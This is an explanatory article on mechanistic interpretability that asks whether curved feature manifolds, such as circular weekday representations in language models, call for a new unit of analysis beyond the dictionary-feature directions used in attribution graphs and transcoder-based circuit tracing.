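# Whether feature manifolds require a new unit of analysis for circuit-level interpretability

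## Features, circuits and manifolds: what the question asks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test the proposal. Researchers who divide the network in the wrong places may describe every part correctly and still miss the mechanism. The kind of part an explanation uses is its unit of analysis. A circuit is a set of these units, with the connections among them, that together explain a behaviour of the model, such as completing a sum.

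Recent work on language models usually takes a direction as its unit of analysis, meaning a fixed pattern of activity that can be stronger or weaker. Since 2024, researchers have found that models represent some variables, such as weekdays and numbers, on circles or other curves, which span several directions. Researchers disagree about whether circuits therefore need a new unit, partly because they dispute the evidence and partly because they are answering different questions.

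### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each layer of the model changes these numbers. A token's numbers at one layer form an activation vector, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The model's weights are a separate set of numbers that are learned in training and then stay the same for every input.

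Nearly all current language models are transformers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe the channel through which a transformer's layers communicate, the residual stream. For each token it is simply the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A layer reads from the stream by a linear map and adds its result back in. Writing x for the stream as it enters a layer, the layer makes two updates:

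x′ = x + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention heads move information between tokens, and each head has two separable parts. The query-key part determines which tokens the head attends to. For the current token i and each token j up to and including it, the head computes a score, xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, and softmax turns the scores into weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one. The output-value part determines what the head copies. It applies a second matrix, W_OV, to each source token and adds up the results, weighted by Aᵢⱼ, to give Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ. The score is an inner product, so it depends on how well two vectors line up after W_QK transforms one of them. This is one place where the shape of a representation could affect what the model does.

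The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the entries in the stream and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the stream. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

Neurons are a poor unit of analysis because many of them respond to unrelated things, although early work treated them as the unit. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Attention heads have the same problem. The coordinates of the residual stream are no better, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the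 model's behavior unchanged.

### Directions, superposition and dictionaries

One explanation for these mixed neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when features occurred often, but stored more when features were rare. This caused some interference, but rare features are seldom active at the same time and so seldom interfere with each other. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most k of m features are active at a time, on the order of k² log m neurons are enough both to store the features and to read them out linearly. For a fixed k,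 capacity therefore grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

This rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space, with length representing intensity. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the evidence supported the weak form and doubted the strong one, and in a later review of the essay regretted not having called the strong form wrong outright. A single clear counterexample counts against the strong form. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, because its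 defender can always reply that the counterexample was never among the "some". They propose that any claim about linear representation should specify the model, layer, feature and data.

If features are directions, something has to find them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on a model's activation vectors. It approximates each vector x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

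where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction of length one, and fᵢ(x) ≥ 0 is the activation of feature i on this input. The activations come from an encoder, f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), with learned weights W and offsets c. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The penalty does essential work. There are usually far more directions than dimensions, so countless combinations would reproduce x, and only the demand for a sparse one narrows the choice. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features.

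Two relatives of the autoencoder, transcoders and crosscoders, matter for circuits. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input through sparse features and so approximate the layer's computation as well as its activations. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders, which read from and write to several layers, so that one feature can replace near-copies at each layer. A dictionary feature is a direction learned by any of these tools, together with its non-negative activation. Dictionary features are the nodes of attribution graphs, the circuit diagrams that researchers draw for single prompts.

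### A week on a circle

A dictionary feature carries one number, which measures how strongly something is present. Some variables have a value as well as a strength. If a text is about a weekday, for example, the value is which weekday it is.

Suppose a model places the seven days at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, in a plane inside its activation space. Neighbouring days are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart:

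| Day | Angle (degrees) | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Tuesday | 51.4 | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 102.9 | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 154.3 | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 205.7 | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 257.1 | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 308.6 | (0.62, −0.78) |

The circle is a feature manifold, a curved, low-dimensional set of activation vectors along which a variable changes. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because one number, the angle, locates any point on it. Its embedding dimension is 2, because the smallest flat subspace that contains it is a plane.

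No single direction puts the days in order. Reading off a direction means projecting the points onto a line, and the first coordinate in the table is one such projection. It gives the same value to Tuesday and Sunday, to Wednesday and Saturday, and to Thursday and Friday. Turning the line by 10 degrees breaks the ties but yields the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Every angle fails because the projected value rises along one half of the circle and falls along the other. At most five consecutive days stay in sequence, and a line cannot represent the week's return from Sunday to Monday.

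Single directions can still represent the days of the week. Suppose each day has a dictionary feature whose direction d points at that day and whose activation is ReLU(5 d·x − 4). On Tuesday, the Tuesday feature has activation 5 − 4 = 1. The inner product with the Monday and Wednesday directions is only 0.62, so 5 d·x − 4 is negative for those features and their activations are zero. Seven features therefore reproduce the seven days exactly, with one feature active for each day. At a point on the circle halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, both features have an activation of about 0.5, and their sum points at exactly the right angle but falls about 9 per cent short of the circle. Covering one manifold with many dictionary features, each active on a limited stretch of it, is called tiling.

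Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, present a general model in which an activation vector is a sum Σ ρ(x) v(x) over the features present, where ρ is a feature's strength and v is a unit vector in that feature's own subspace. If v is constant, the feature is an ordinary direction. If v varies continuously with the feature's value and is different for every value, it traces a shape with the same topology as the variable, such as a curve for a span of years or a loop for hues or dates of the year.

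These shapes are seldom as neat as the circle above. In real models, weekdays lie on loops that bend into further dimensions. Modell and colleagues suggest that this bending lets later layers, which read by linear maps, recover more functions of a quantity. From an arc in two dimensions, a linear map can recover a quantity z but not, say, z². Making every polynomial in z up to degree p readable takes a curve that winds through p + 2 dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) interprets the shape as a compromise over how many dimensions to use. A separate dimension for each value of a count would be wasteful, but one dimension for all of them would leave neighbouring values too hard to tell apart. On either account, the embedding dimension can be well above the intrinsic one.

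### Three questions in one

Asking whether feature manifolds require a new unit runs together three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

1. Does the model represent the variable on a manifold?
2. Does the model's computation use that geometry?
3. Is a description in terms of the manifold better than one in terms of directions?

The question about representation is where the activation vectors lie. Seven points, one for each day of the week, are weak evidence for a circle, because a closed curve can be drawn through any seven points. Points between them are more informative. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), researcher Chris Olah suggests looking at a phrase like "midnight on Tuesday". If its activation vector lies between those for Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that the representation is continuous rather than a handful of directions that happen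 to occur together.

Whether the computation uses the circle is a separate question. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between how a representation forms and whether anything downstream depends on it, and note that studies often conflate the two. If the rest of the model only has to detect whether the day falls on a weekend, it can use a single direction. The direction midway between Saturday and Sunday gives both days a value of 0.90 and no other day more than 0.22, so a threshold is enough and the circular arrangement isn't needed. If the model has to name the day two days later, it could use the geometry by rotating the plane by 102.9 degrees, or it could use a lookup table with one detector and one stored answer per day. Both methods would give the same answers from the same activations.

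Even if a model does use a rotation, there is more than one way to describe it. A rotation is a linear map, so it carries the Monday direction to the Wednesday direction and the Tuesday direction to the Thursday direction, and a graph with those edges would contain no errors. Conversely, "add two days" might be the most convenient summary of a model that actually uses a table. Which description is better depends on the standard, and researchers apply at least four.

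One test is whether the description is true, meaning that it matches what the activations are and what they do. Descriptions in different units can both pass this test, as the rotation shows. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

Two descriptions can both be true and still differ in length. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the added complexity when a dictionary breaks one simple object into many pieces and interactions. In a small example from Smith, a model that combines three colours with three shapes needs six features, but a large enough dictionary may learn nine, one for each coloured shape, which hides the fact that colour and shape vary independently. A fair comparison would also have to count what the manifold description adds, since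 it must specify the curve and how position on it corresponds to the variable.

Control by intervention tests whether changing the unit changes the behaviour as the explanation predicts. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of candidate units, sets out the basic measurement, which compares the model's normal output with its output when one internal quantity is forced to another value. The unit determines which changes an experimenter thinks to make. To turn Monday into Thursday, someone who works with the circle would move the vector round it, while someone who works with straight lines might move the vector directly from one point to the other. Halfway along that line, the vector would be 0.22 from the centre and not close to any day.

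Another standard is discoverability without labels. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. An analyst tracing the weekday circle would typically average the activations for each day, which requires already knowing to look for weekdays. Gurnee and colleagues concede that the geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and, though straightforward for known continuous variables, is hard to carry out when nobody can say what the coordinates should be. This standard may matter more than brevity to anyone hoping to find mechanisms that nobody suspected.

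People have proposed three broad answers. The first is that directions suffice as the unit of analysis. Much of the argument for this comes from Olah's note: each point on a manifold, scaled up and down, forms a ray with a fixed meaning, so a manifold amounts to a continuous, infinite collection of one-dimensional features. On this view, the important properties are that features add together and that scaling a feature changes only its intensity, and manifolds can have both. Olah expected most existing methods to carry over with little change.

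People can argue from the same note that the manifold itself should be the unit, because according to the note no ray in the collection is privileged. Seven detectors cover the week, but so would nine, or the same seven rotated by 20 degrees. They would say that if the choice of rays is arbitrary, the explanation should treat the whole circle as one part, which the model rotates.

Others hold that the two descriptions refer to the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues write that a set of discrete features and their interactions can "sometimes" be equivalent to a manifold and its transformations. This leaves open how often the two are equivalent, and whether the equivalence extends from the representation to the computation.

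All of these answers locate the unit in the activations. Smith raises the possibility that circuits are instead the primary objects, and that features are only occasional by-products of computations whose rules the model never represents. For example, a model might move a chess knight correctly without any direction or curve in its activations that represents how knights move.

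## 2020 to March 2025: single directions become the nodes of circuits

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of a network whose nodes are directions in activation space and whose edges are the weights between them (recounted in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They were studying vision models, where many neurons seemed to respond to one recognisable thing, so a single neuron could serve as a direction. Neurons in language models respond to too many unrelated things for this, so researchers loosened the definition and used attention heads or entire MLP layers as nodes. This was often enough to find where in a model a behaviour happened, but these larger components also perform several unrelated functions, so identifying one explains rather little about what it does in a given case.

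### From heads and neurons to dictionary features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used dictionary features as circuit nodes in place of heads and neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and treated each feature's activation as a step in the model's computation. To find the features behind a choice such as "is" or "are", they compared pairs of prompts like "The teacher" and "The teachers". A feature matters if, while the model processes the first prompt, setting the feature to its activation from the second changes which verb the model ranks as more likely. Testing every feature this way would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients.

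On subject–verb agreement, a feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features. Autoencoders don't reproduce activations exactly, so Marks and colleagues kept the leftover error at each location as its own node. Each error node is a whole vector, which can carry far more information than a neuron, and the model's performance dropped sharply when they removed the error nodes in the residual stream.

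Edges were a harder problem. A feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it through all of the layer's neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the size of the effect changes from input to input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates some later feature on one input. That observation leaves open whether English surnames would activate the later feature too. Their transcoders, which stand in for the MLP layer, give a cleaner answer. The contribution of feature i to a later feature j at the same token is

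zᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where zᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i on this input, dᵢ is the vector that feature i writes to the residual stream, and eⱼ is the vector with which feature j reads from it. Only the first factor depends on the input. The second is a fixed weight between two features, much like the edges in the definition from 2020.

### Building an attribution graph

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic turned this into a general procedure and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The procedure produces an attribution graph, which describes how a model arrived at one token on one prompt.

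The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xˡ is the stream at layer l, aˡ the vector of feature activations there, and ŷˡ the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output, then

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ W_dec(k→l) aᵏ, summed over all layers k ≤ l

JumpReLU turns values below a threshold into zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Letting each feature write to many layers shortens the graph, because models often amplify the same information layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer had a path through seven Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. However, the longer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features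 that reinforced each other. If the original model does the same, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism.

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding, because Ameisen and colleagues excluded the easiest tokens by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, and because each layer of the replacement read a residual stream that earlier errors had already altered. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes this kind of test from one in which every layer reads the original model's stream. The two should give similar results only if the replacement is close to perfect.

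Transcoders have improved since, although the evidence is mostly on other measures. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model. With JumpReLU, 32.17 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs remained unexplained, at an average of 452 active features per token. The paper's own method, which keeps only the 360 strongest features across all layers, left 27.07 per cent unexplained and produced more complete graphs. A simpler variant with a fixed number of features at each layer left 27.64 per cent unexplained, so most of the gain came from abandoning JumpReLU, which had left 41.2 per cent of the features dead. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a rate of agreement much higher than 50 per cent, at 98.7 per cent for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but it used a small set of prompts from one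 kind of task, so this is weak evidence about ordinary text.

The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining the original, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the transcoder's error on each MLP output, and add those errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns and the denominators used to normalise the residual stream at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the outputs match the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

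Freezing attention and normalisation makes everything between the output of one feature and the input of another linear. The edge from a source s to a target t is therefore

Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ adds up all the linear routes between the two, whether straight along the residual stream or through the output-value parts of attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to the value that JumpReLU then compares with the threshold. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for the output logits (the scores a model gives to candidate next tokens) and for the errors. Error nodes have outgoing edges and no incoming ones, so a path that leads back to an error node stops there.

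Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges, scale each node's inputs to add up to one, and put the results in a matrix A. The sum A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, gives each node's influence on every other node along paths of all lengths. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, which usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500.

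The remaining nodes still contain a lot of repetition. The research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three separate features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so an analyst merges the three features into a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues did this by hand after finding that no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. Later, *ADAG* (2026) grouped nodes automatically, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built the graph from neurons.

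The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the last step is to test it by changing features in that model. For "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum, which combine to give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The approximate size stayed the same, but the last digit became 8, as if the model had added 9 and 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though the same reasoning predicts 92. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. These experiments are a weaker test than they seem, because with attention frozen, a direct edge is almost certain to pass when the experiment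 repeats the arithmetic that produced it. The real test is whether effects further along the path match the graph's predictions.

### A graph with three nodes

In 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published an account of their attempts to replicate and extend this work. One of the graphs they describe is for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which lead to "Austin", and there are also direct paths from Dallas to "Austin".

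Here is a version with three nodes and invented numbers. The Dallas feature has an activation of 4. An attention head carries its output to the Texas feature at the last word of the prompt. The head's attention weight is frozen at 0.8, and the rest of the route multiplies by 0.625, so the linear weight is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

| Edge | Source activation | Linear weight | Edge value |
|---|---|---|---|
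| Dallas → Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Texas → "Austin" | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Dallas → "Austin" | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

The Texas feature receives an input of 2. If its threshold is 1.2, it passes this on unchanged, and the logit for "Austin" receives 3 from Texas and 1 directly from Dallas, for a total of 4. For pruning, the influence of Texas on the output is therefore 3/4, or 0.75. The influence of Dallas is 1, made up of 0.25 directly and 0.75 through Texas.

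Suppose half of the Texas feature's input had come from an error node. Only 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625 of the influence on the output would then trace back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this fraction the replacement score. They also report a more lenient completeness score, which gives credit for each node whose immediate inputs are mostly features or tokens. In one of their example graphs, the two scores were 0.61 and 0.80. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

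Suppose an experimenter lowers the Dallas activation from 4 to 3. Texas falls to 1.5 and the logit receives 2.25 + 0.75 = 3, a quarter less than before, which is consistent with the edge values. If the experimenter lowers Dallas to 2 instead, Texas receives only 1, which is below its threshold, so it switches off and the logit receives 0.5, an eighth of the original amount. The edge values are exact for this prompt when nothing is altered, but they are a guide only to the effects of small changes. If a weaker Dallas feature also made the head attend to a different word, the factor of 0.8 would be wrong too.

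### What the format assumes about its units

Every node in such a graph has a single activation. This suits a feature like Texas, which is present to some degree, better than it suits the weekday circle. If seven dictionary features tile the circle, the position on it depends on which features are active and in what ratio, so no single node represents it.

Every edge is also a single number. The rotation that moves the week two days forward is a linear map from one plane to another, which takes four numbers:

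(x, y) → (−0.22x − 0.97y, 0.97x − 0.22y)

This sends Monday, at (1, 0), to Wednesday, at (−0.22, 0.97). A graph of dictionary features instead has seven correct edges, one for each day, but it does not record the angles between features, so an analyst cannot tell from the edges that all seven are the same movement.

A graph describes one prompt, so the analyst wouldn't normally see all seven source features. If the prompt mentions only Monday, the other six have zero activation and their edges vanish. But the part of wₛₜ that runs straight along the residual stream is the same on every prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues tried to read mechanisms directly from these weights. Their main obstacle was interference, because millions of features share one stream and pairs that are never active together can still have large weights between them. To avoid this in arithmetic, they kept only features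 active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for sums ending in 5 received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". A graph of features can therefore cover a whole task, at least when the analyst knows which inputs belong to it.

Linear edges also limit what one step can compute. Suppose a feature sums contributions from two numbers and is active when the total is above zero. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the two pairs of problems have the same combined input. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in a single step from features for the separate numbers. The graphs show an intermediate set of lookup-table features, each for a combination such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues note that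 the model's own neurons face the same constraint, so these features needn't be an artefact of the transcoder. They also say there is no guarantee that their features are the most economical way to divide up the computation.

### Why a head attends where it does

Because the original method freezes attention, its graphs show what an attention head moved from one token to another but not why it attended there. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made the graph essentially useless on many prompts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph explains this with an edge from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show how the model picked out that word, which is the interesting part, even though simpler methods had already explained this kind of copying in smaller models.

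In July 2025 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing half. If both vectors in the attention score xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ are sums of dictionary features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

score = Σₘ Σₙ fₘ(xᵢ) fₙ(xⱼ) (dₘᵀ W_QK dₙ) + terms for the constants and errors

Here fₘ and dₘ are the activation and direction of feature m. The largest terms show which feature pairs contributed most to the head's attention score. For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles specifically. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from "Sally" only where these heads compute their scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic aunts' names instead.

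The method is harder to apply when two features are many layers apart, because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, but this makes the edges through MLP layers nonlinear. The method also explains attention scores, whereas the attention pattern depends on how the scores of all the tokens compare. Finally, there are a great many pairs to read, though changing the model can reduce the number. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 with sparse attention, in which explaining 90 per cent of the attention's contribution to graph edges took 16.1 times fewer token pairs than in the ordinary model.

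Pairs of features may be too small a unit for some heads. Kamath and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that check whether two things fit together, such as "banana" and "yellow", and others that respond when they clash. The same heads also helped to check whether 18 + 5 is 23. The eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive in the first kind of head and mostly negative in the second. This pattern can be seen without a dictionary and summarises many feature pairs at once. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) goes further and divides the space in which queries and keys interact into low-dimensional subspaces. Scores are high when a query and a key align within one of them.

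By 2026 query-key attributions were a routine tool at Anthropic, where Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built them into *HeadVis*, a program for inspecting attention heads. One head they examined attends from the second part of a year to the first, as in "1" followed by "776". Attributions on individual examples suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tested the years one by one, it attended strongly only up to 1986. The attributions gave a reasonable explanation for each prompt, but combining them did not give the head's general rule.

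### Stated limits and what replication found

Ameisen and colleagues list further problems. Error nodes sometimes hide everything of interest. In one request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph also contains only active features, although a model may give an answer because a feature did not activate. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress a set of "can't answer" features, and an analyst has to know to add the suppressed features to the graph.

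Features can also be too specific, even where no curve or circle is involved. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. They work around this by grouping features into supernodes, but different features in a supernode may be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism is general.

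They also reported a test of faithfulness, in which they made matching changes in the corrected replacement and the original model and compared the results. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the effects diverged considerably over further layers. This supports the graphs as coarse descriptions of the mechanism but gives much less reason to trust their details.

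Lindsey and colleagues reproduced many of the original findings on small open models and found the graphs generally sensible, with some pieces missing or uninterpretable. Cross-layer transcoders did better than separate ones for each layer, though not dramatically. When they trained a GPT-2 transcoder further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, it worked, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model can apparently match the original's predictions better without yielding better graphs, which is a reason for caution about the 50 per cent figure. The tools have also become easier to use, and the open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) handles models of up to 14 billion parameters.

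Goodfire's part of the replication used a task that researchers had already analysed by other means. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 has to continue with a number above 11. An earlier study had found neurons that favour larger years across the whole range of starting years. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports some far narrower features. One affected the output only for starting years between 6 and 14, and another only for 11. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, which may partly explain their narrowness, and suggests that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

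Lindsey and colleagues describe the graphs as "execution traces", which show how a model adds 57 and 39 but don't directly show how it adds numbers in general. They also report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, because training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not shape. For addition, their example, other researchers had found evidence that models place numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry, while the graphs contain lookup-table features. As with the weekdays, a table and a rotation can give the same answers, so a transcoder's match with the model's outputs doesn't show which one the model uses.

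## 2024 to early 2025: circular features and the first case for a larger unit

The case for geometry predates attribution graphs by almost a year. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reports circles for weekdays and months inside ordinary language models and claims that these circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in some tasks. The first version came out in May 2024 as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. The title changed because of an argument about the word "linear", and much of the early dispute concerns that word.

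### When a feature can't be split

Two coordinates can describe any set of points in a plane, so a picture of a circle doesn't prove much. Engels and colleagues asked instead whether a candidate feature splits into simpler ones. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a vector to each relevant input, and they look at how those vectors are distributed. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates yields two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

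- The parts are separable: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b), so knowing one part says nothing about the other. The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- The distribution is a mixture: for some share of the inputs b is zero and only a varies, and these inputs don't overlap with the rest. Dog breeds would be an example if each breed had its own direction and only one was active at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, and their mixture index is the largest share of points that fall in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index, which despite the name means it is hard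 to separate, and a low mixture index. The weekday feature had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. Seven exact points evenly spaced around a circle would have a mixture index of 2/7, or about 0.29, because a line can pass through at most two of them.

These tests are statistical and measure only where the vectors fall. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the "degree" of reducibility is partly subjective.

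### Circles in a dictionary

To search for irreducible features, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are designed on the assumption that features are single directions. Two dictionary features might span a plane, but both would have to be active for most points in it, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A large dictionary should instead cover the circle with many features, with neighbouring ones pointing in similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped dictionary features by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes.

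This method found weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, each arranged in order around a circle. It also found weekdays and months in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. The circles mostly appeared in the second and third principal components, the directions in which the points vary most after the first. The first component tracked intensity, so the whole shape is more like a cone than a circle.

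Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekdays ranked 9th for irreducibility, the years 15th and the months 28th. A different way of combining the two indices put the months 105th. Three circular calendar features would be weak evidence for changing the unit of analysis everywhere. Engels and colleagues didn't know why they had found so few interpretable examples. They may have failed to recognise others, most such features may have more than two dimensions, or there may not be many.

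Jake Mendel drew the opposite conclusion in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. Circles are easy to see because they lie in a plane, and researchers already knew about them from small networks trained on modular arithmetic. Mendel thought it more natural to assume that such structure is everywhere than to assume superposition "plus an occasional circle".

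Mendel's main argument is that even a perfect dictionary, which accurately describes every feature and when it is active, leaves out how the features are arranged. Someone could use it to build a new activation space with the same features in almost any nearly orthogonal arrangement. The superposition hypothesis treats that arrangement as unimportant, apart from correlations between features. But the new space would lose the order of the days, which a later layer might need. Providing the dictionary's vectors would restore the order without explaining it, just as providing a model's weights doesn't explain the model. Mendel was unsure whether the gap should be filled by a collection of separate explanations, an addition to superposition, or a theory that replaces it.

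### Moving Monday round the circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Pairing each day of the week with each duration from one to seven days gives 49 prompts, and the equivalent pairings for months give 144.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
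| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has both circles but does about as well as guessing on the arithmetic problems, so a circle in the activations does not show that a model can compute with it.

For the other two models, the experimenters intervened on the activation vector of the token that names the day or month. They reduced this vector to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a unit circle. To turn Monday into Thursday, they set the vector's position in the plane of the circle to Thursday's ideal coordinates and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. They didn't copy activations from any particular Thursday prompt. If the model then answers as if the prompt had said Thursday, the two coordinates are enough to specify the day.

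In early layers, intervening on the circle worked almost as well as copying in the entire activation vector from a prompt with a different day. It usually worked better than copying only the five principal components, though that comparison slightly favours the circle. The five-component version left the rest of the vector unchanged, so other traces of the original day could remain there, while the circle version averaged them out. The effect fell off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt.

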